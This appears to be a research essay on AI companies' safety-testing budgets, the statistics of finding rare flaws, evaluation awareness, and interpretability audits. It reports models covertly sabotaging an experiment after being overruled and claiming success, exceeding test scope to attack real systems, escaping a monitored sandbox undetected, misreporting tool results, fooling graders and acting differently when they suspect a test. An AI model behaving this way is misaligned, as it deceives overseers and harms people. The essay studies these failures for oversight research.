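The Anthropic result is the least reliable. A reader of the forum version of Finke's post pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts many of its safety posts. All three companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so published work overstates safety's share of all research on those models. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its share. Finke acknowledges that the method gives every item equal weight, whether it was a short post or a year's work by twenty people. The count is decent evidence of what companies choose to publicise but weak evidence of how much effort they put into safety research.

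Staff numbers should be a better guide to spending, since salaries are a real cost. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimated that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). A large airliner holds perhaps 300 or 400 people, which suggests a total in the hundreds. The estimate doesn't settle which jobs count, and the total could change a lot if it included security engineers or the people who run safety filters. Almost any definition would leave out researchers on a capabilities team who happen to notice a flaw.

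Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. A safety team of 50 with many agents might therefore run more tests than a team of 200 could in 2023. But someone has to look at the results, and the same paper found that even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. The number of people may still matter more than the number of agents for finding flaws that a person has to recognise as odd.

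### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

The most famous figure in this area is OpenAI's promise, made in July 2023, to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to superalignment over four years. Superalignment is its name for the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI set up a team to work on the problem, and part of the plan was to find flaws through automated searches for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model.

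The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Most of these sources were unnamed, and some may have left on bad terms, but Leike's public complaint is consistent with their account. No public accounts show how much computing power the team received.

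Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the computing it set aside would soon have been a small share of its total. The 20% applied only to what the company had secured by mid-2023. OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing about threefold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that pace, 20% of one year's spending equals about 7% of the next year's and 2% of the year after that. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a safety budget there would have to quadruple every year to keep the same share.

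OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic does less than OpenAI once promised. OpenAI pledged 20% of a fixed stock of computing to one project, whereas Anthropic estimated that all its safety work used 6% of one week's R&D. Reporting has improved since 2023 because a company has now reported a share after the fact, which someone could in principle check. Anthropic says it will embed outside evaluators from several organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and have them monitor figures like this one.

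### Time for testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its newest models from months to days. Some testers of one forthcoming model had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

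Both accounts can be true. Automated tests cover far more conversations in a week than people do, so a shorter testing period doesn't necessarily mean less testing. But some of the work is hard to speed up. Testers need time to notice something suspicious and design a new test for it, and if a flaw appears only after a model has worked continuously for days, it takes days to observe even once.

Public information since then is too patchy to show a trend. The three figures measure different things. Mythos Preview's six weeks were a period of internal use, GPT-4's six months were the whole gap before release, and the much shorter periods in the 2025 report were the time that particular testers had with a model. Developers don't routinely publish what would be more useful, which is the number of days that testers had with something close to the final model, how many testers there were, and how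 much computing they had.

### What public testers have to spend

Government testers publish more about their funding than AI companies do, but they have much less money. The British government started the body that became AISI with £100 million in 2023. By 2025, AISI put its funding at £66 million a year, or somewhat under $90 million. The United States gave its newer institute up to $10 million for 2024.

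Anthropic spends more than $100 million a day on computing at the rate You reports for the third quarter of 2026, so AISI's yearly funding would cover less than one day of it. That comparison is harsh, because nearly all of Anthropic's computing is used for something other than looking for flaws. The rough figure of $360 million for six months of safety computing is about eight times AISI's funding over the same length of time. AISI has to spread its money across several developers' models and a wide research programme, but it also gets some things without paying market price, including access to unreleased models and to publicly funded computers.

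AISI's funding may have risen since 2025, but it would have had to quadruple in a year to keep pace with Anthropic. Public testers will therefore probably depend more on choosing good questions and on what developers let them see. Extra effort would not necessarily find many more flaws.

### Which comparisons hold up

No one can use the public figures to rank Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by how hard they look for flaws. Only Anthropic has published a recent figure for the share of computing used for safety, and that figure covers one week. Olson's headcount describes the industry more than any one company, and Finke's publication trends depend heavily on which web pages each company uses.

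Tracking one company over time is more promising. If Anthropic repeats its July estimate with the same categories, readers can see whether safety's share has changed, even if the categories are imperfect. The new estimate should cover a longer period, because a single week could fall just before a release, when testing is heavy, or in the middle of a big training run.

A fair comparison between companies would need common categories and someone to check them. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the type of work and who ran it, then publish totals. They want to verify that companies have slowed down, so they mainly separate work that makes models more capable from everything else. Safety research would be grouped with ordinary customer service, so a total for flaw-finding would need a further split.

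They also expect companies to game the system. They think the basic version is too weak to withstand this, but argue that extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough to show, in their example, whether a company had cut its capabilities research from two-thirds of its computing to a fifth. It would be much less useful for safety, where an error of six percentage points could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported.

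## Does more testing find more hidden flaws?

If a flaw appears at random, more testing does find more, and simple arithmetic gives the return. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p each time someone gives it a task. It gets through one test without misbehaving with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester's chance of seeing the flaw at least once is therefore:

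1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in 1 in 10,000 tests, which is about how often Claude Mythos Preview got round network restrictions in training, a tester who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10% chance of seeing it. The chance rises to about 95% with 30,000 tests and 99% with about 46,000.

Often a tester has seen no failures in n tests and wants to know how common the flaw could still be. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the failure rate p that would give only a 5% chance of n clean tests in a row. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. So after 1,000 clean tests, the model could still fail on one task in 333. If customers give it a million tasks a day, that is about 3,000 failures a day.

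The returns from extra testing also diminish quickly. A model might have 40 flaws: ten that appear in 1 task in 100, ten in 1 in 1,000, ten in 1 in 10,000 and ten in 1 in 100,000. On average, 1,000 tests would reveal about 17 of them, 10,000 tests about 27 and 100,000 tests about 36. Quadrupling the tests from 1,000 to 4,000 would reveal about six more. Real flaws won't be spread so evenly, but the common ones will still turn up first, and each further batch of flaws will take more tests to find than the last.

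All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use, that they are independent of each other (a thousand rewordings of one question are not), and that the tester recognises the flaw when it appears.

### Forecasting from a small sample

An ordinary test records only whether the model failed. A model that refuses two questions in a test might still answer one of them harmfully once in 50 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured this probability for each question and used it to predict failures too rare to appear in its sample.

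Their method relies on a regularity in the most dangerous questions. In an invented example, a tester tries 1,000 questions and finds that the worst 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third each time the group gets ten times more select, the threshold for the worst 0.01% is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460, and for the worst 0.001% about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60. The tester may not have seen a single harmful answer, but can predict that among 100,000 such questions there will be one that works about once in 60 tries. (In practice, Jones and colleagues converted each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores.)

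Researchers had a model write questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From the results of 100 to 1,000 questions, they forecast how likely the most effective question among 10,000 to 90,000 would be to succeed. They tested two Claude models and the versions of those models before post-training. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Some forecasts missed badly, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

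A developer can still learn something useful about 90,000 questions by asking 900. For each question, calculating the probability of one specific harmful sentence takes a single pass through the model, while estimating the chance of any useful answer requires sampling many replies. But the method assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the real ones. Someone also has to define the bad behaviour beforehand, so the method can show that a known kind of failure is more common than it looks but can't find a kind that nobody thought of.

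*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour without sampling enormous numbers of transcripts. The behaviours include swearing and switching language, so a good method might have helped with the Russian replies from Claude Opus 4.6. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by brute-force sampling and then trains a copy of the model on them. A tester using this baseline still has to find the flaw by brute force before the trained copy can generate more examples.

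### More runs, or better places to look

Several recent searches suggest that choosing the right situation to test matters more than repeating the same test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour in simulated workplaces. They thought up a scenario, had an automated auditor act it out with the model under test, and read the transcripts themselves. When they found a striking case, they ran the same scenario 20 times on each of several models.

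In one scenario, an AI agent at an AI company objects to an experiment, and the project lead overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the transcript Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the run had completed successfully. Kimi K2.6 made one undisclosed change, and the other ten models did nothing covert in a total of 200 runs.

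At a rate of 11 in 20, two runs would have exposed the sabotage about 80% of the time, so the other 18 mainly helped to measure how common it was. The hard part was coming up with the scenario. Lynch and colleagues refined it mostly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and they warn that a low rate for another model may only mean that they hadn't found the version that would trigger sabotage in that model. Twenty clean runs are also weak evidence, because they are still consistent with a sabotage rate of around 15%.

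AISI's hacking test in July 2026, in which agents acted against real people, is a similar case. Most of the events involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of showing the problem. The test was revealing because of its set-up, which had internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. A test without internet access could have shown the same willingness to act against simulated people, but a tester might have dismissed that as part of the exercise.

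Anthropic varied the effort much more when it searched its own records. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three cases of Claude getting into outsiders' real systems. Reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have given about a 2% chance of seeing any of the three cases. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

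Anthropic searched about 3,400 times as many transcripts and found nothing new of that severity. This is reassuring about one kind of incident, especially because the wider search found the four known cases again. But the filter looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would tend to miss flaws that didn't involve the internet. All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built with the same kind of configuration mistake. Someone who checked that partner's network settings could have found the cause without reading any transcripts.

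Reading more transcripts also helps less when the monitor reading them has a blind spot. AISI had models try to escape a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it did try, in the weakest environment, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported. That is about 16% of all runs. The version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. But if a monitor misses a particular trick every time, running it on ten times as many transcripts won't reveal that trick.

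### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Extra testing works differently when the hidden flaw is a capability, because a single success proves that the model can do something, however rarely it does so. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence. The model might succeed with more time or better tools, so ten long attempts may reveal more than a thousand short ones.

The tasks also have to be hard enough to show the limits of what a model can do. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so through testing alone. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgment relied partly on trends from earlier models and a small amount of information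 from Anthropic.

AISI has measured how long it takes to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak. That time rose about 40-fold from one generation of models to the next, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement from December 2025. A team that gave up after an hour would have broken into the older model but might have declared the newer one secure. AISI found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested.

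Both the rate of a harmful tendency and the situation that triggers it matter. Gemini's sabotage required a disagreement with the boss, write access to the right folder and a reason to think that open resistance would fail, but no unusual skill. A long list of difficult coding problems could easily miss that combination of conditions.

### When the model suspects a test

A bigger problem for the arithmetic is that p may differ between tests and use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported AISI's results from pre-release tests. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

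In the worst case, Mythos 5.2 behaves perfectly whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and only the other 4% of runs show how it would act for a customer. A flaw with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would then show up in 1 test in 250,000. The chance of finding it with 30,000 tests would fall from 95% to about 11%, and getting back to 95% would take 750,000 tests. If the model considered in every run that it might be in a test, no number of these tests would reveal the flaw.

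That is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or without changing its behavior. The best way to find out is to change the model's suspicion and see whether it behaves differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did this with OpenAI on o3, an older model, by editing its written reasoning. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). If the same proportions held for a rare flaw, testers would need a little under twice as many tests to make up for this effect, which would be expensive but manageable. However, a 2026 model may not react as o3 did.

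In other cases the effect was unclear or seemed to go the other way. In 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because it thought the situation wasn't real. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the July test as a simulation. They found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat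 bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because the people in the July test were real.

Anthropic has measured how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices, but has given little indication of the direction of the effect. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, a judging model found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 took the situation for a test and let this shape a choice. The shares for Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticizes Anthropic for barely estimating whether these choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Readers would need that estimate to correct the audit's results. The 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible because they come from different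 tests and a model can consider a possibility without acting on it.

OpenAI's findings about its own models are similar to AISI's. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), describes more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had separately found that agents wrote much less reasoning after being told a monitor was watching.

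Counting how often a model says it may be in a test will probably become less useful. AISI found that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. A model with that ability hardly needs to write down a suspicion to act on it, and readings of Mythos Preview's activations have already shown several times more suspicion of being tested than it expressed in writing.

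Improvement is also hard to interpret when models may suspect they are being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when testers repeated the July scenario, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). More runs of the same scenario would measure the improvement more precisely but wouldn't settle the disagreement.

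### Tests built from real use

One way to make tests more realistic is to build them from real sessions. A replayed session contains the clutter of real work, so a model should find it harder to distinguish from actual use than an invented office with fictional colleagues and a secret that is suspiciously easy to find.

OpenAI built tests from failures that staff had seen in its long-running model. When the model's results on these tests improved, it also behaved better in real use. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over very long sessions, which may explain some of the failures. After OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions, it stayed within bounds for longer. OpenAI gives no figures for either improvement, but it was right to check behavior in real use, since a test is useful only if better results on it go with better behavior outside it.

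More realistic tests bring p in testing closer to p in use, but they don't reduce the number of tests needed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a method that estimates how often a model misbehaves in conversations like those it has with users. Its creators acknowledge that such direct testing can't measure sufficiently rare behaviour with much precision. A test based on an incident also comes too late to catch the first occurrence.

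Training on the tests is another danger. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has improved its model or merely taught it to game the benchmarks. Developers can guard against this by testing on incidents they kept out of training.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, as of July, misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Two of the argument's eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing. Anthropic bases the second claim partly on its alignment tests. It also lists among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common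 than it believes.

On October 20, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

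Relying on limited capability makes sense when the tests are in doubt. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, an evaluator can call the risk low without having found every flaw. But this reassurance weakens as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered a different part of the same report, on AI systems automating AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for this danger.

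Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they had to take its account of the tests largely on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the changes made after its comments were minor. METR had much more access for the November review, including to extensive unpublished data.

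When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent disclosures about models' behaviour in hacking tests. Tests meant to measure the models' abilities had therefore changed Anthropic's view of how the models were inclined to behave.

### Does a bigger budget find more flaws?

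No published study appears to link a company's total safety budget to the number of flaws it finds, and outsiders could hardly do one without public totals. The studies above vary something narrower, such as the number of questions or transcripts, so they offer little evidence of how a larger total budget would affect the number of flaws found.

Simply comparing companies' spending with their known flaws would be misleading. A company with more capable models or more users will probably have more flaws to find, and one that publishes more of its incidents will appear to find more. Companies also spend more after they find problems. Anthropic, for example, searched 481 million transcripts because it had just found a fourth incident. In such cases, spending and known flaws would rise together even if the extra spending found nothing.

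The study would also need a common definition of a flaw, a measure of severity, and a way to separate money for finding flaws from money for fixing them. Cotra points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk and that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Without such standards and methods, one company could count as a single flaw what another counts as twelve.

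A better design would keep the model fixed and vary the amount of testing. A developer could give several equally skilled teams the same unreleased model, randomly assign each a budget of one, four or sixteen units of staff time and computing, and stop them from sharing results. Each team should split its budget between new scenarios and repeated runs in the same proportion, so that differences in strategy aren't mistaken for effects of effort. Someone who didn't know the budgets would then decide which findings were real and which were duplicates. After release, the developer would record the flaws that surfaced in use and check which teams, if any, had found each one.

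## How do companies look inside a model before release?

More testing can't correct for a model that behaves differently because it suspects a test, and transcripts often don't show why a model did something strange. Interpretability can help with both problems because it lets auditors examine a model's activations as well as its words. Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of doing this before release, first for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and then for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

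### One audit, step by step

An audit usually starts with a suspicious transcript. Anthropic found one by having an automated auditor put Opus 4.6 into awkward situations. In the transcript, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The right answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the code tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. The user got the right answer but a false account of where it came from. Such a false account would be a serious fault in an agent reporting whether its software tests had passed.

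The auditors then read the model's activations from around the time it answered. Patterns associated with bugs and deception were active, so the auditors considered whether the model was lying on purpose.

To check this, they used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal pattern contributed to a particular output. The graph showed that the tool's result pushed the model towards 492, but an answer the model had worked out while reading the question, before it called the tool, pushed more strongly towards 491. The deception patterns became active only once the model wrote the false result. When the auditors had the model write the user's next message, it produced lines such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model had probably not set out to deceive anyone, but once it had written the false report, it represented the report as false. If the auditors had stopped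 after their first reading, they might have reported that Opus 4.6 lied deliberately.

The last step is to get the results to people who can act on them. In the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, staff from alignment, interpretability and security combined their findings into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before Anthropic opened the model to wide internal use. For the release of Opus 4.6, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided what level of safeguards the model needed, based on a report on dangerous capabilities and another team's critique of that report. Anthropic judged that none of the issues it found in Opus 4.6, including the misreported results, reached a concerning level.

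### Probes, features and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for each token. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in these lists, which are patterns where some numbers rise and others fall together.

A probe detects one such direction. To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers record activations on prompts that describe a test and on matching prompts that don't, then subtract the second group's average from the first's. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had three. If the average is (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for the test prompts and (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) for the others, the difference is (0.8, 0, 0.1). To score a new activation, researchers multiply each of its numbers by the matching number in the difference and add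 up the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.58 and one of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.10, so the first is more like the activations from test prompts.

Probes take little compute, but they detect only what researchers thought to look for. They can also pick up other differences between the two sets of prompts used to build them, such as formal wording. Anthropic found its evaluation-awareness probe for Mythos Preview somewhat noisy, and the probe's scores agreed only weakly with those from a second method.

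A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts to start from. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features on any one token. In a common version, training minimises

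‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.

The features come without names, so researchers or another model label each one by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. One feature in Opus 4.6 made "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely, so it was easy to label. But a deception feature can activate when a model is merely reading about a liar in a novel. A sparse autoencoder may also never have learned the feature an auditor needs.

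Steering tests whether a direction affects behaviour. Researchers add a multiple of the direction v to the activations h while the model runs, giving h + αv, and observe how its behaviour changes. A negative α suppresses the concept that the direction represents. Anthropic found that strengths above roughly a tenth of the typical size of an activation made Opus 4.6's output degenerate. Because any interference might change behaviour, it also steered with meaningless directions as a control, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

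Steering can reduce unsafe behavior even when it amplifies a feature linked to that behavior. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to finish a task and tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active at the time. When Anthropic suppressed that feature, the model did the task by ordinary means and did not look for credentials. When Anthropic amplified it, the model also looked for credentials less, because it more often stopped and refused. The feature seems to represent both the dangerous idea and the fact that it is dangerous. An auditor who finds such a feature active therefore can't assume that suppressing it will make the model safer.

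### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in English. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, takes a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short explanation. (Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 calls an early form of the verbalizer an activation oracle.) The second, the activation reconstructor, estimates the activation's original list of numbers from the explanation alone.

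Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise the average squared reconstruction error:

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here z is the verbalizer's explanation of h, and AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from it. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the real activations from the explanations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller reconstruction error. The idea is that an explanation good enough to rebuild the activation must contain much of the activation's information.

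They report quality as the share of variance explained:

share explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and the rebuilt ones at 0.15 from the originals, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. The tools in the May 2026 paper reached 0.6 to 0.8. This does not mean that 60 to 80% of the sentences are true. The unexplained part could be unimportant, or it could include the one fact that an auditor needs.

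This objective doesn't require readable English. In some early experiments, the explanations degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text, which by itself typically gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. To check whether the two models had developed a private code, they tried paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Each change made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

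### How the tool invents details

Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that help rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a set of royal annals that the passage never mentioned. The claim is false, but its subject is close enough to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original. The verbalizer also receives only a single activation, not the passage, so it cannot check which records the passage was about.

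Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from explanations and found that removing a true claim damaged reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim about the right subject did more damage than removing an unrelated one, so the verbalizer still gets some reward for false claims that are on the right subject. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, which suggests that more training of this kind won't reduce it.

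Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Auditors use both patterns as rules of thumb. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

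The researchers dealt with this indirectly, by changing things that should affect the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The tool's explanations mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for transcripts of real use, more often when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards evaluation awareness, and less often or equally often when they made the test prompts more realistic. This is decent evidence that the tool tracks something real. It doesn't show that a reading of 20% means the model suspects a test 20% of the time, and the researchers recommend using the figures only to compare conditions.

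They also showed that editing an explanation can change the model's behaviour. Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit words in the explanation with mouse words, converted the original and edited explanations back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between the two. The model then switched to a mouse rhyme about half the time.

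### What the audits found

| Finding | Did behaviour show it first? | What the internal reading added | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 replies in the wrong language | Yes | A likely cause, which led to malformed training data | Anthropic reports the problem only in early versions |
| Opus 4.6 misreports a tool's result | Yes | Evidence against planned deception | No change reported; release went ahead |
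| Opus 4.6 wavers between two answers to a maths problem | Yes | Evidence that it had memorised a wrong answer | No fix reported; about 70% rarer in Mythos Preview |
| Opus 4.6 suspects tests without writing so | Partly | Which tests raised suspicion | Release went ahead; researchers planned the same check for later audits |
| Mythos Preview breaks rules and occasionally hides it | Yes | Signs that it represented these actions as violations | Anthropic adjusted training in response to the behaviour |
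| Mythos Preview tries to fool a grader | Partly | The apparent purpose of an odd line of code | No change reported |
| Mythos Preview empties files that it can't delete | No | Monitoring of features picked out the transcript | Anthropic fixed some problems found this way, but does not say whether this was one |

In the language case, the internal reading was most useful for showing when the model began to represent the language of its reply. One distressed user, whose mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka, wrote in English and got a reply in Russian. The mention of vodka does not seem to have caused this. Anthropic found that a Russia feature became active at the word "next", before "vodka" appeared, and a written explanation of the activation at that word also mentioned Russian. The model still replied in Russian when "champagne" replaced "vodka". In five transcripts,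 each with a different language, the model represented the language well before writing in it. This persistence led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect half-translated examples in the training data, which they then found.

In the maths case, Opus 4.6 kept working out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then writing 48, with growing signs of distress. Anthropic traced the 48 to a feature that was already active while the model read the problem. This error also came from training, which had wrongly rewarded 48 as the correct answer.

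Simpler methods can sometimes find such causes too. Anthropic struggled to link the increase in some unwanted behaviour during Mythos Preview's post-training to particular features. In some cases it had more success searching the training data for phrases and commands from the bad transcripts. An auditor might also have found the faulty language data by searching for English prompts with replies in other languages, although the internal readings made it much clearer what to look for.

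### Suspicion that the model doesn't write down

AISI tested an early version of Opus 4.6 over three working days. Without access to the model's activations, AISI still found hints that it could recognize tests without saying so. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

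Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the natural language autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness in 16 sets of tests. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the tool's explanation of any of 50 randomly chosen tokens mentioned evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in ten of the 16 sets, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being evaluated. For comparison, the tool flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from staff coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer.

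During the audit before release, Anthropic had already used steering to estimate how much suspicion of being tested affected the model's behaviour. Suppressing one evaluation-awareness direction in Opus 4.6 moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful requests. The steered model misbehaved more than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero. Anthropic points out that a model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case suppressing the suspicion also removes a useful defence. Steering reduced unstated awareness on the blackmail test, but much of it remained, so the result does not show how the model would behave with no suspicion.

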